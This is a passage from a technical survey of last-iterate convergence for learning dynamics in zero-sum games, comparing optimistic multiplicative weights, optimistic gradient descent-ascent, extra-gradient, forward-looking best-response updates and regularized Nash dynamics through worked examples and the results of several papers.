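An OMWU player can also slow down near the edge. If heads has probability 10⁻²⁰, an update that doubles it changes the strategy by only 10⁻²⁰, however good heads has become. Play might therefore have a limit point (a pair of strategies that it approaches again and again) that is on the edge and is not an equilibrium. At such a point, all of each player's actions that keep positive probability must earn the same, since otherwise their ratios would still be changing. Orabona had to rule out a neglected action, meaning one that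 has limiting probability zero but would earn strictly more than the actions in use.

The argument against neglected actions goes by contradiction:

- While play is near the limit point, each round multiplies the probability of a neglected action by at least some fixed factor ρ above 1. A proportional jump of that size costs movement, measured by KL divergence, of at least a constant times the action's new probability. Since the total movement is finite, the probabilities of neglected actions, added up over all the rounds that play spends near the point, have a finite sum.
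- Except for its neglected actions, the limit point behaves like an equilibrium. The KL distance to it can therefore rise only by amounts proportional to their probabilities, plus a term that the movement controls. Both have finite sums, so the rises still to come after a late enough round add up to almost nothing. If play comes very close to the limit point after that round, it can never leave the neighbourhood.
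- If play stays there for ever, the probability of a neglected action grows by the factor ρ in every round and must eventually exceed one half. But near the limit point its probability is close to zero.

So no limit point has neglected actions, and every limit point is an equilibrium. The KL distance to any such point has a limit, which is zero because play comes arbitrarily close to the point. The whole sequence therefore converges to it.

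Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 and always got stuck on the neglected actions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the boundary argument. Both the "Thinking" and "Pro" versions had proposed the right approach from the problem statement alone, but neither could carry it out. Orabona then wrote a document with every partial result and asked the Pro version to complete the proof from it. One inequality in the document seems to have been decisive. It bounds the change in KL distance to an arbitrary point instead of to an equilibrium, and the step that traps play near the limit point depends on it. Orabona calls the inequality obvious but says researchers don't normally use it because one of its terms is hard to control.

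The theorem gives no rate, so it is compatible with convergence that is arbitrarily slow.

### What earlier work had already proved

Orabona presents the theorem as the first of its kind. But two years earlier, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, credited two older papers with showing that OMWU converges in games without a unique equilibrium.

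The older of the two, *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) by Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, proves convergence without assuming a unique equilibrium. There are two reasons to doubt that this settles the question for OMWU. The first is that the theorem concerns a different rule, the extra-gradient method, which goes back to Korpelevich in 1976. In this method, the players compute a tentative next step, then use the payoffs at that point to take the real step from where they started. Lei and colleagues objected in 2020 that this uses payoff information twice per round and so falls outside the usual framework of no-regret learning. Daskalakis and Panageas also described the work as being about "other dynamics".

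In the running example, the KL distance falls immediately with an extra-gradient step, from 0.1438 to 0.1390, a level that OMWU reaches only in its third round. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* describes its method's convergence as monotonic, but OMWU with an uninformed first step does not converge monotonically.

Orabona objects to the proof itself. One step needs a regularizer that is differentiable everywhere, including the edge of the strategy space, but the entropy penalty behind MWU has infinite slope there. Repairing that step would show only that the actions in use earn the same payoff, and would not cover the neglected actions. Orabona reports the same flaw in V. V. Semenov's 2017 extension of Popov's proof. Another note, *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent* (2019), offers corrected statements of claims from the paper by Mertikopoulos,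 Lecouat and colleagues, though it concerns play with random noise.

The flaw doesn't matter in games with an interior equilibrium, such as matching pennies with a duplicated "heads". In these games, the KL distance to that equilibrium stays bounded, which keeps play away from the boundary, so Popov's argument still works. The boundary argument is needed when there are several equilibria and all of them lie on the boundary, as happens if player 1 can also forfeit in this version of matching pennies.

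The second paper that Cai and colleagues credit is *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021), by Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, which studies rules that adjust their own step sizes. The claim to be first holds against the work of Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, but it has not been checked against this paper, which Orabona does not discuss. Either way, Orabona's paper contains a full proof that OMWU converges with a fixed step.

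The result also settles a question that Lei and colleagues had left open. They had extended the contraction argument to smooth convex-concave problems, but only for players who start near an equilibrium at which every unused action does strictly worse than the used ones. Their simulations suggested that neither a nearby start nor a particular step size was necessary.

### Games in which the forecast does harm

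All these theorems concern zero-sum games with fixed payoffs. Cheung and Piliouras compared the two rules outside that class, using the volume method used earlier to prove that MWU is chaotic. Volumes are hard to track under OMWU because it uses two past rounds, so they approximated it by a rule that needs only the present state. They did this by treating OMWU as a numerical scheme for a differential equation in which each player responds to the current payoff plus η times its rate of change. One round of the approximate rule multiplies small volumes by 1 − Cη², plus smaller terms, whereas one round of MWU multiplies them by 1 + Cη² with the same C.

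In a zero-sum game C is never negative, so OMWU contracts volume where MWU expands it. In a coordination game, where both players receive the same payoff, the sign of C reverses, so OMWU expands volume and MWU contracts it. Cheung and Piliouras call this a no-free-lunch result. It implies that OMWU is chaotic in coordination games while each player keeps the probabilities of at least two actions away from zero.

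How bad this is depends on the game. If matching pennies is changed so that both players win when the sides match, the fifty-fifty pair is still an equilibrium, and so are both heads and both tails. With η = 0.2, one round near the fifty-fifty pair multiplies areas by about 1.04 under OMWU and by 0.96 under MWU. Yet play leaves the fifty-fifty pair under both rules, because a small common lean towards heads grows by about 24% per round under OMWU and 20% under MWU, and the players end up coordinating on one side. In this game, OMWU expands areas while moving faster towards a good outcome. Cheung and Piliouras caution that contracting volume doesn't by itself imply stability, so their result is better evidence about predictability than about how well the players do.

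OMWU fails more definitely when the payoffs change over time. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, constructed a zero-sum game that alternates between two payoff matrices. Each player chooses heads or tails. If the choices differ, player 1 wins 1 in odd rounds and loses 1 in even rounds, and if they match, nothing is paid. Both versions have the same unique equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. For every small enough step size, OMWU's KL distance to that equilibrium goes to infinity unless the players start there.

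The forecast causes this because it extrapolates from the last two rounds, while the payoffs reverse sign every round. Near the equilibrium, the previous payoff is roughly the negative of the latest one, so twice the latest minus the previous is about three times the latest. The players therefore react three times as strongly to the latest payoff just before it reverses. With η = 0.2, the KL distance near the equilibrium grows by about 6% every two rounds, compared with 2% under plain MWU.

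The extra-gradient version of MWU converges in the same game. Its look-ahead uses the current round's matrix, so it stays correct when the sign changes, and near the equilibrium the KL distance falls by about 2% every two rounds. Feng and colleagues prove convergence for every periodic game whose matrices share a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, provided that η times the norm of the largest matrix is below 1. In their simulations of games without a common equilibrium, extra-gradient play settled into a repeating orbit, while OMWU went to the edge.

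The extra-gradient method requires players to know what they would earn against each other's tentative strategies, which an opponent in a real match has no reason to reveal. Wei and colleagues note that, unlike OMWU's, its regret can grow in proportion to T against a hostile opponent. The alternating game is close to a worst case for a forecast based on the previous round. If the payoffs changed slowly, the latest payoff would be a reasonable guess of the next.

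## A two-action game on which optimism is very slow

In 2024 Cai and colleagues used a family of games with two actions per player to show that OMWU itself can be very slow. The constants that make the rate of Wei and colleagues useless in some games are therefore not just an artefact of the proof. OMWU converges in every game of the family, but for any number of rounds, there is a game in the family whose players are still far from equilibrium after that many rounds.

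### The game and its equilibrium

The entries below are what player 1 pays player 2, so player 1 wants them small. The parameter δ lies between 0 and ½.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability that player 1 plays top and y the probability that player 2 plays left. Player 1's expected loss is ½ + δy from top and 1 − y from bottom, which are equal when y = 1/(2(1 + δ)). Player 2's expected payoff is (½ + δ)x from left and 1 − x/2 from right, which are equal when x = 1/(1 + δ). Both players are indifferent between their actions at these values, which form the game's only equilibrium. Player 1 plays bottom there with probability δ/(1 + δ), so the equilibrium is within δ of the edge of the strategy space. For δ = 0.01, player 1 plays top 99.0% of the time and player 2 plays left 49.5% of the time.

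Optimism is slow here because of player 2's payoffs. Left beats right by (1 + δ)x − 1 per round, which is at most δ even if player 1 always plays top, whereas right can beat left by as much as 1. Player 2 can therefore learn to prefer right quickly but can unlearn it only very slowly. Player 1 can change preference quickly in both directions, because top beats bottom by ½ − (1 + δ)y, which ranges from ½ to about −½.

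### One lap of the game

Let u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)) be the log-odds of top and left. These are twice the a and b used for matching pennies. Apart from the forecast, each round of OMWU adds η times top's advantage to u and η times left's advantage to v. The numbers below are estimates for δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, with both players starting at fifty-fifty. Cai and colleagues mark three points in time during play.

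Player 1 moves towards top until T1, the first round in which x reaches its equilibrium value of 0.990. This takes about 130 rounds. At the start, player 1 plays bottom half the time, so right is much better than left for player 2, and y falls. Top then becomes better than bottom for player 1, and x rises. By T1, y is down to about 0.08.

T2 is the round in which y returns to its equilibrium value. Between T1 and T2, left is the better action for player 2, but by no more than 0.01 per round, so v rises by at most 0.001 per round. It has to climb from about −2.5 to roughly 0, which takes some 2,500 rounds. Top has had the lower loss for player 1 all this time, so by T2 u has grown to about 68 and player 1 plays bottom with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

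After T2, bottom has the lower loss, but player 1 keeps playing top because OMWU uses cumulative losses, and the lead that top built up over 2,500 rounds takes about as long to undo. A player who looked only at recent rounds would start to play bottom. While player 1 plays top, left stays slightly better for player 2, and y drifts past its equilibrium value. T3 is a round in this stretch when y is a fixed margin above one half.

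| Moment | Round (about) | x | y | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| T1 | 130 | 0.990 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| T2 | 2,600 | 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| End of player 1's stay at top | 5,100 | 0.990 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

From T1 to T2 the gap stays below 0.01, because against a player who always plays top, left earns 0.51 and right earns 0.50, so player 2's choice hardly matters. Someone who watched the match for 2,500 rounds would wrongly conclude that it had converged. After T2 the gap climbs to 0.42, well above its starting value of 0.25.

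Once x drops below 0.990, right is much better than left again and y falls fast. At about round 5,200 the players are at roughly (0.52, 0.50), almost where they started, and a new lap begins. The KL distance has fallen from 0.64 to about 0.60. But the average strategies over the lap are within 0.001 of the equilibrium, because both log-odds have returned almost to their starting values.

Cai and colleagues simulated this game with δ = 0.01, using 1,000 digits of precision because x comes so close to 1. Later laps trace ever smaller half-ellipses that slowly approach the equilibrium, and the gap repeatedly rises and falls. They also ran the game with η = 0.1 for three values of δ, which Grand-Clément (2024), in *On the convergence of learning dynamics in games*, lists as 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The length of the flat stretch between T1 and T2 was inversely proportional to δ, as the argument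 predicts. By the estimate above, it lasts about 500, 2,500 and 5,000 rounds, respectively.

### The theorem

Cai and colleagues prove that for every small enough δ and every constant step η up to ½, some round later than c/(ηδ) has a duality gap of at least c′, where c and c′ are positive constants that do not depend on δ or η.

The impossibility result follows by contradiction. Suppose that some function f of the numbers of actions and T bounded OMWU's duality gap after T rounds in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and that f went to zero as T grew. From some round T₀ on, f would be below c′ for all two-action games at once. But if δ is so small that c/(ηδ) exceeds T₀, the game has a gap of at least c′ in some round after T₀, which contradicts the bound. So no such f exists, however slowly it goes to zero.

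The proof's constants are loose. For OMWU, c is about 0.017 and c′ is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the proof covers only δ below about one millionth. The impossibility result still holds because it needs only that c′ is positive. But the theorem alone does not show that the gap gets as large as 0.42. The evidence for that comes from the simulations and the direct calculation.

The same theorem covers other optimistic FTRL rules, which also count the latest payoff twice but penalise extreme strategies differently. Cai and colleagues check it for the squared Euclidean length, the log barrier (minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities) and the Tsallis entropies, a family that generalises the usual entropy. They attribute the slowness to a lack of "forgetfulness". All these rules act on the whole sum of past payoffs, so an old lead counts as much as a new one. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent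 (OGDA), which is forgetful, converges quickly on the same game.

OMWU can be just as slow in larger games. If each of the two actions is replaced by n identical copies, the copies share the original action's probability equally, so OMWU plays the 2n × 2n game as it played the small one, with the same gap. The theorem covers only fixed step sizes, but Cai and colleagues conjecture that the slowness persists when the step size changes during the match, since a shrinking step makes the players even slower to leave a wrong action. When they simulated OMWU with a step that adapts to the payoffs seen so far, the cycles were smaller but each took longer to complete.

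Both players use OMWU in the theorem. Grand-Clément, who coauthored it, also ran matches between an OMWU player and a gradient player, and concluded that one player who does not forget seems to be enough to cause slow convergence. In the lap above, the overshoot comes from player 1's memory, so it probably matters which player forgets.

### Uniform and game-dependent rates

This is consistent with the convergence theorems of the previous section. The constants in the rate of Wei and colleagues may depend on the game, whereas Cai and colleagues proved that no single bound, chosen before the game, works for all games of a given size.

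Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, call the first kind of rate "universal" and the second "uniform". This report uses "game-dependent" for the first kind because "universal" is easy to misread. A game-dependent rate for OMWU gets worse as π, the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to any action, shrinks. The leading constant in the rate of Wei and colleagues is at least of order exp(1/π). In the game with δ = 0.01, π is 0.0099 and exp(1/π) is about 10⁴⁴.

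Convergence in that game is much faster than this bound, though still slow. By the eigenvalue formula for play near equilibrium, the KL distance falls by a fraction of about η²δ/4 per round. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it halves about every 28,000 rounds. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1 and the same step size, it halves about every 280 rounds.

Orabona, whose convergence theorem gives no rate, regards the slow game as complementing the theorem, not contradicting it. The difference between converging and converging quickly matters to anyone who wants to use OMWU, because a player who doesn't know the equilibrium doesn't know π either, and so can't use a game-dependent rate to tell how long to wait. Small values of π are not unusual, since π is small whenever the equilibrium uses some action only one time in a hundred.

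### Where the energy is flat

The 2024 proof follows one family of games step by step. In May 2026 Lazarsfeld and colleagues gave a more general explanation using the energy function described earlier. When the equilibrium is interior, changes in this function match changes in the KL distance.

With V again standing for the sum of the two players' payoff variances, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in every round after the first,

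(1/20) η²V ≤ fall in energy ≤ (5/4) η²V.

The estimate of ½η²V from the previous section lies between the two. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(4(54‖A‖ + 9)), where ‖A‖ is again the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In matching pennies, this limit is about 1/470.

So OMWU always loses energy, but the loss is tiny when V is tiny. V is tiny whenever both players put nearly all their probability on one action, or when the actions they do mix earn almost the same. The energy function has very little curvature in the first case. If player 1's total for top leads by 68 after scaling by η, player 1's share of the energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, equals the larger total to about thirty decimal places, so the function is practically a straight line there. (Lazarsfeld and colleagues call it flat, meaning flat in curvature and not in slope.)

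OMWU's forecast has little effect where the energy function has low curvature. OMWU's inward pull comes from the difference between the latest payoffs and the previous ones. Where the energy function is nearly straight, a player's strategy barely reacts to new payoffs, so the opponent's payoffs barely change from one round to the next. Twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones is then nearly equal to the latest payoffs, and OMWU makes almost the same move as plain MWU.

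The lap described above fits this account. The KL distance falls by about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per round at the start, but only by about 10⁻⁷ per round around T2. Over the whole lap it drops by about 0.035. Less than 0.001 of that comes from the 5,000 or so rounds that player 1 spends next to the edge, and the rest comes from the other 260 rounds.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues illustrate the effect with two games, each run for 1,500 steps with η = 0.2, a step size far larger than their theorem allows. In the first game, both players' equilibrium probability for their first action is 0.5 and play starts at 0.25. In the second, it is 0.9 and play starts at 0.5. Play converges much more slowly in the second game. If the payoffs in the two games respond equally strongly to changes in strategy, then by the eigenvalue formula the contraction near equilibrium is about 7.7 times slower in the second.

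To get a rate, they bound V from below:

V ≥ s² w² · KL.

Here w is the smallest probability that either player currently gives to any action, and s measures how strongly the payoffs respond when the strategies change. Each round therefore multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 − η²s²w²/20. This factor can be close to 1 because the players are near the edge, which makes w small, or because the payoffs barely respond to some change of strategy, which makes s small even if the equilibrium is right in the middle. Lazarsfeld and colleagues construct games that have one problem without the other.

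Because the KL distance never gets much above its starting value, w cannot fall below a certain level, and this gives a bound for the whole match:

KLₜ₊₁ ≤ 2 KL₀ · exp(−(1/20) η² s² exp(−2Λ/π) t).

Λ depends on the equilibrium and the players' starting strategies, and equals ln 4 if both players start uniformly over two actions. The new bound removes a leading factor of order exp(1/π), about 10⁴⁴ in the example, from the rate of Wei and colleagues. But the rate inside the exponential still contains exp(−2Λ/π), which is about 10⁻¹²² in the same game, so the bound remains useless there.

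They also prove a lower bound with the same kind of dependence on π, and conclude that theirs is optimal. For every T of at least 3 they construct a two-action game with π = 1/T in which

KLₜ ≥ KL₀ · exp(−40 η² exp(−1/π) t) for every t up to T,

for a set of starting points of positive volume. This deserves a careful reading. The bound covers only the first 1/π rounds, and the starting points give each player's second action a probability below exp(−2/π). It shows that OMWU can have stretches of exponentially slow progress next to a corner. It doesn't show that play in that game remains so slow for ever. Once play is close to the equilibrium, the eigenvalue formula gives a contraction of about η²π² per round, which is slow but nothing like exp(−1/π).

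The energy argument extends to games with more than two players. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a linear rate for optimistic FTRL in multiplayer harmonic games, under a mild regularity condition and without assuming a unique equilibrium. It also identifies which equilibrium the players reach from a given start. Zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium are harmonic, so the slow family belongs to this class, and the constants in the new rate must also depend on the game.

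### The best round so far

Best-iterate convergence is appealing because the gap in the slow game is only 0.004 at round 130, and a player who could keep that round's strategy would not be affected by the gap at round 5,100.

The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues also considers a weaker alternative to the last round, a round picked at random from the match. The expected gap of a random round is the average of all the gaps. In the slow family, OMWU has a constant gap for about 1/δ consecutive rounds, starting after at most order (1/δ) ln(1/δ) rounds. So no uniform bound on its average gap can shrink faster than 1/log T.

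The logarithm looks like an artefact of the proof. The KL distance doesn't grow after the first round, so v can't fall much below −2.8, and player 2's return takes order 1/(ηδ) rounds, with no logarithm. In the example with δ = 0.01, the average gap over the first 5,100 rounds is about 0.13, half the initial gap. The same estimate gives an average of about 0.13 over the first 5/(ηδ) rounds for any smaller δ, which would rule out any uniform convergence rate for a randomly chosen round.

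The best round has a better guarantee than the last one. Cai and colleagues prove that in two-action games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and an interior equilibrium, OMWU with a uniform start and a step size of at most 1/10 reaches a gap of at most order T^(−1/6) in at least one of its first T rounds. This bound does not depend on the game.

- By T1, the gap has been as low as 2π at least once, and until then the best gap so far falls roughly like 1/t. In the example, 2π is 0.02 and the gap at T1 is 0.004.
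- The average gap over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/4) π^(−1/2). To see where this comes from, cut the match into blocks of B rounds. Within a block, the two players' total regret is at most of order 1/π. Their best responses can also change during a block, but the payoffs drift so slowly that this costs at most order B√T over the whole match. The total, T/(Bπ) + B√T, is smallest when B is about T^(1/4) π^(−1/2). Dividing by T gives the bound.

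The first bound is small enough when π is below T^(−1/6), and the second is small enough when π is larger, so the result does not depend on π.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve the rate to T^(−1/2), up to a factor of √(log T), for the same class of games with payoffs between −1 and 1. Their proof has three cases instead of two. Write π₁ and π₂ for the smaller equilibrium probabilities of the two players. For T up to order 1/(π₁π₂), the best gap is at most of order max(1/T, min(π₁, π₂)). From there up to about 1/(π₁π₂)², ignoring a logarithm, some round has had a gap of order π₁π₂. In the slow game with δ = 0.01, this product is 0.005, the same as the gap at T2. For larger T, their energy bound shows that even the last round has a small gap. They conjecture that the rate also holds with more actions, but their proof relies on tracking where play goes, which is much easier with two actions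 per player.

This favorable result applies only to the duality gap. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also measure the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over both players' actions, of the absolute differences between the current and equilibrium probabilities. For every T, they give a two-action game in which, from a uniform start, the total variation distance is at least 1/3 and the KL distance is at least 1/9 in each of the first T rounds.

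In equilibrium, each player uses their first action with probability 1 − π, where π = 1/(6eᵀ). Player 2 has an incentive to use their first action more only once player 1 plays theirs with probability above 1 − π, which requires log-odds of about T + 1.8. Player 1's log-odds rise by less than 1 per round, so they don't reach this threshold in T rounds, and player 2's probability of using their first action never exceeds one half. The gap can still become small, because once player 1 almost always plays their first action, player 2's two actions earn nearly the same.

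The table collects the guarantees for OMWU with a fixed small step, a uniform start and a unique interior equilibrium.

| Guarantee | KL distance | Total variation | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round, game-dependent | linear rate | linear rate | linear rate |
| Last round, uniform | none | none | none |
| Random round, uniform | none | none | no faster than 1/log T |
| Best round, uniform | none | none | about T^(−1/2), for two actions per player |

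The last entry depends on the uniform start. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that, for any T, the gap can stay above 1/6 throughout the first T rounds if player 2 starts extremely close to a pure strategy. Their rate still holds for starts near uniform.

The players can find the best round without knowing the matrix. The gap in a round is the most that player 2 could have gained minus the least that player 1 could have lost. Player 2 sees the first number and player 1 the second, so they only need to exchange one number per round and store the best pair of strategies so far. This gives them an approximate equilibrium but does not improve the payoffs they collect along the way, which come from the strategies they actually play.

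## Rules that forget, regularize or play the average

In the slow two-action game, player 1 had to undo a lead that top had built up over 2,500 rounds. Later rules remove such leads, change the payoffs so that play settles faster, or have the players play their running average strategies. All three approaches work, but each has a drawback.

### Projection as a way to forget

OGDA makes the same forecast as OMWU but adds payoffs to probabilities instead of multiplying. Each player keeps a base strategy, written with a hat, and plays a strategy one forecast step ahead of it. If Π(z) is the point of the simplex nearest to z, player 1's rule is

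p̂ₜ₊₁ = Π(p̂ₜ + η Aqₜ), pₜ₊₁ = Π(p̂ₜ₊₁ + η Aqₜ),

and player 2 does the same with −Aᵀpₜ. When a step leads out of the simplex, the projection cuts off the excess, and the rule keeps no record of it.

In matching pennies with η = 0.2, the duality gap near the equilibrium shrinks by about 10.6% per round under OGDA and 2.1% under OMWU. The difference comes entirely from the effective step size, because a gradient step moves a fifty-fifty strategy twice as far as a multiplicative one. Near the equilibrium, OGDA with η = 0.1 therefore behaves like OMWU with η = 0.2.

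OMWU's multiplicative step shrinks as a probability approaches 0 or 1, but OGDA's gradient step does not. The table compares the two rules on the slow game with δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and a fifty-fifty start. The OGDA figures are estimates by the same method as the earlier ones for OMWU.

| | OMWU | OGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Round in which x first reaches 0.990 | 130 | 30 |
| Round in which y returns to its equilibrium value | 2,600 | 1,000 |
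| Largest duality gap after that | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Rounds for the squared (OGDA) or KL (OMWU) distance to halve near equilibrium | 28,000 | 270 |

Player 2 still moves slowly under OGDA, with y rising by only 0.0005 per round while player 1 plays top. But player 1 stays at exactly x = 1 during this time and accumulates no extra preference for top, so x starts to fall as soon as y passes its equilibrium value and bottom becomes the better action. Play then spirals into the equilibrium from a distance of about 0.01. The simulation by Cai and colleagues shows the same path.

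The projection has to act on the strategy itself. If player 1 kept a running total of payoffs and projected only the total, as in the version of gradient descent that Bailey and Piliouras studied, the unprojected "probability" of top would be about 12 by round 1,000. Player 1 would then play top until that number fell below 1.

Programs that solve poker show a similar contrast. Regret matching plays each action with a probability proportional to its positive accumulated regret. Regret matching plus does the same but resets negative totals to zero after every round. The two have similar regret guarantees, but solvers built on regret matching plus perform far better. Cai and colleagues point out that regret matching corresponds to FTRL, and regret matching plus to projected gradient descent. Researchers had already guessed that regret matching was slow because it built up too much negative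 regret. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) studies the last iterate of a newer related rule.

Forgetting may also protect a player from exploitation. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that a clever opponent can exploit MWU in repeated first-price auctions because MWU follows average past rewards. They also cite later work showing that gradient descent does not have this weakness.

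### A rate for every game of a given size

In 2020 Wei and colleagues proved that OGDA's duality gap, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order 1/√T, but left open whether the gap in the last round is as small. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, 2022) independently proved that the last iterate's gap is also at most of order 1/√T, with a fixed step and without assuming that the equilibrium is unique. The constant depends only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. OMWU cannot have a uniform rate of this kind.

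The gap can rise from one round to the next, so Cai and colleagues (2022) track another quantity, the tangent residual. It measures how strongly the payoffs push the players in directions they can move without leaving the strategy space. For OGDA, the sum of the squared residual and a small correction never rises if η is below 1/(2‖A‖). A bound on the total movement shows that this sum is small in at least one of the first T rounds, so it is also small in the last. Cai and colleagues found the correction by computer, with a search over sums of squares of polynomials. Gorbunov and colleagues also used a computer to find their proof.

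No method in the broad class that includes OGDA can beat 1/√T uniformly. In matching pennies, the guarantee is very loose. Gorbunov and colleagues give explicit constants for η = 1/(4‖A‖), which is 0.125 here, and from the usual start their bound on the gap is still about 0.24 after 10,000 rounds, while the actual gap is below 10⁻¹⁴ after 1,000.

OGDA can forget, but its guarantees worsen polynomially with the number of actions, whereas those for the averages of MWU and OMWU worsen only logarithmically. The projection is also hard to compute when a neural network represents the strategy, which matters for the use described at the end of this section.

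### Best responses as forecasts

A multiplicative rule can also forget if it looks further ahead. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLBR-MWU, in which each player first takes a tentative MWU step with a very large step size ξ, so that the tentative strategy is nearly a best response to the opponent's current strategy. Each player then returns to the starting point and takes an ordinary MWU step of size η against the opponent's tentative strategy. If ξ equals η, this is the extra-gradient method.

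Matching pennies shows why a large ξ helps. Suppose that the tentative strategies are exact best responses. If player 1 leans towards heads, player 2's best response is tails, so player 1 updates as if facing tails for certain. The half log-odds then follow

aʹ = a − η sign(a), bʹ = b − η sign(b),

as long as neither is zero. Play no longer circles the equilibrium but heads straight for it. From the usual start with η = 0.2, a goes from 0.549 to 0.349, 0.149 and −0.051 in three rounds. Then it gets stuck, jumping between 0.149 and −0.051 for ever, while the duality gap alternates between 0.15 and 0.25.

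A finite ξ removes the jitter. With ξ = 1, the KL distance near the equilibrium falls by about 32% per round, compared with 4.2% under OMWU. Fasoulakis and colleagues proved that play converges to the equilibrium if the equilibrium is unique, η is small enough, and ξ is large but ηξ stays below 1. In their experiments, FLBR-MWU was on average ten times faster than OMWU on small games, and hundreds of times faster on larger ones.

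The August 2026 paper *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* adds convergence rates for payoffs between 0 and 1. As long as the gap exceeds (4 ln n + 6)η, where n is the number of actions per player, the KL distance falls by at least 2η² per round. The distance starts at no more than 2 ln n, so the gap falls to that threshold within ln n/η² rounds. For a target gap ε, the paper gives a bound of order (1/ε²) log(1/ε) rounds, with a constant that depends only on n, not on the payoffs. The bound covers only the first time the players get that close, and they must choose η based on ε.

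For games with a unique equilibrium, the paper also proves a linear convergence rate when play starts near the equilibrium, with constants that depend on the game. The two results need incompatible values of ξ, so the players have to switch from a large one to a smaller one. In the experiments, they switched once the gap had not fallen for 200 rounds. On rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, play with exact best responses stalled at a gap of about 0.01, then overtook OGDA after the switch. On random games, FLBR-MWU performed about as well as OGDA or slightly worse. It did better on games with low-rank payoff matrices. On the slow two-action game with δ = 0.01, it was much faster than OGDA because y barely overshot its equilibrium value.

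The rule's drawback is regret. Like the extra-gradient method, it needs payoffs against tentative strategies, so the players must actually play those strategies to observe them. The August 2026 paper proves that regret can then grow in proportion to the length of the match, using a start very close to the edge. This proof is not a fully convincing contrast with MWU, because the start must lie exponentially closer to the edge as the match gets longer, and plain MWU would lose for just as long from there. The running example is a better contrast. Once play gets stuck, player 1 loses every tentative round, while always showing heads would have about broken even, so player 1's regret grows by about half a unit per round forever.

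### Adding a penalty and moving it

Another way to stop play from circling is to change the payoffs. Choose a reference strategy r for player 1 and a strength τ > 0, and replace the payoff of action i by

(Aq)(i) − τ ln(p(i)/r(i)).

Player 1 loses some payoff on each action it plays more often than the reference does, and gains some on each action it plays less often. Player 2 gets a penalty of the same form. The modified game has its own equilibrium (p°, q°), which uses every action if the reference does.

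In continuous time, the KL calculation for the replicator equation now has an extra term. Because all of a player's modified payoffs are equal at (p°, q°), the terms that contain A cancel, and the distance from (p°, q°) to the current strategies changes at the rate

−τ [KL(p°, p) + KL(p, p°) + KL(q°, q) + KL(q, q°)].

The distance therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−τt) from every fully mixed starting point. Without the penalty, τ is zero and play cycles forever.

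With the penalty, play converges to the equilibrium of the modified game instead of the original one. In matching pennies, with the usual starting pair (0.75, 0.5) as the reference and τ = 0.2, this equilibrium is at about (0.511, 0.447), where the duality gap of the original game is 0.127. A weaker penalty brings this point closer to the true equilibrium but slows convergence. To reach a gap of ε, the players need a τ of order ε, and the best methods of this kind take order (1/ε) log(1/ε) rounds.

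Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind removed the bias in 2021, in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. Their method lets play settle near the equilibrium of the modified game, makes that point the new reference, and repeats. The reference and the modified equilibrium coincide only at the true equilibrium. In the example, the first move of the reference reduces the gap of the settled point from 0.127 to 0.028, and the second reduces it to 0.006. Near the equilibrium, each move divides the distance to it by √(1 + 1/τ²), or about 5.

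The method works without optimistic updates. Plain MWU on the modified payoffs, with η and τ both 0.2, cuts the squared distance to the modified equilibrium by about 4% per round, because the penalty pulls inward more strongly than the discrete steps push outward. Waiting 200 rounds between moves of the reference is ample.

This is the basis of regularized Nash dynamics, the algorithm behind DeepNash. DeepNash is DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces, and it reached human level. Stratego is far too large for a table of strategies, so DeepNash uses a neural network. The final network is itself the strategy to play, which is a great advantage.

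Later work has varied both the penalty and the schedule. In 2022 Kenshi Abe and colleagues borrowed a mutation term from evolutionary biology, which moves the player's probabilities towards the reference at a fixed rate. Its effect on an action's log-odds grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. They have since refined how the reference moves and proved convergence rates for players who observe noisy payoffs.

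Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, object that many of these guarantees cover only one round, chosen in advance. If the players fix τ for a match of T rounds, the theorem covers only round T. A trivial rule can match that by running MWU for T − 1 rounds and playing the average in the last. A guarantee for every round at once is harder to prove, and with a penalty that weakens over time, the proven rate falls to about T^(−1/4). Restarting with a weaker penalty might give a better rate, but Cai and colleagues report a gap in the analysis of one paper that claimed it does.

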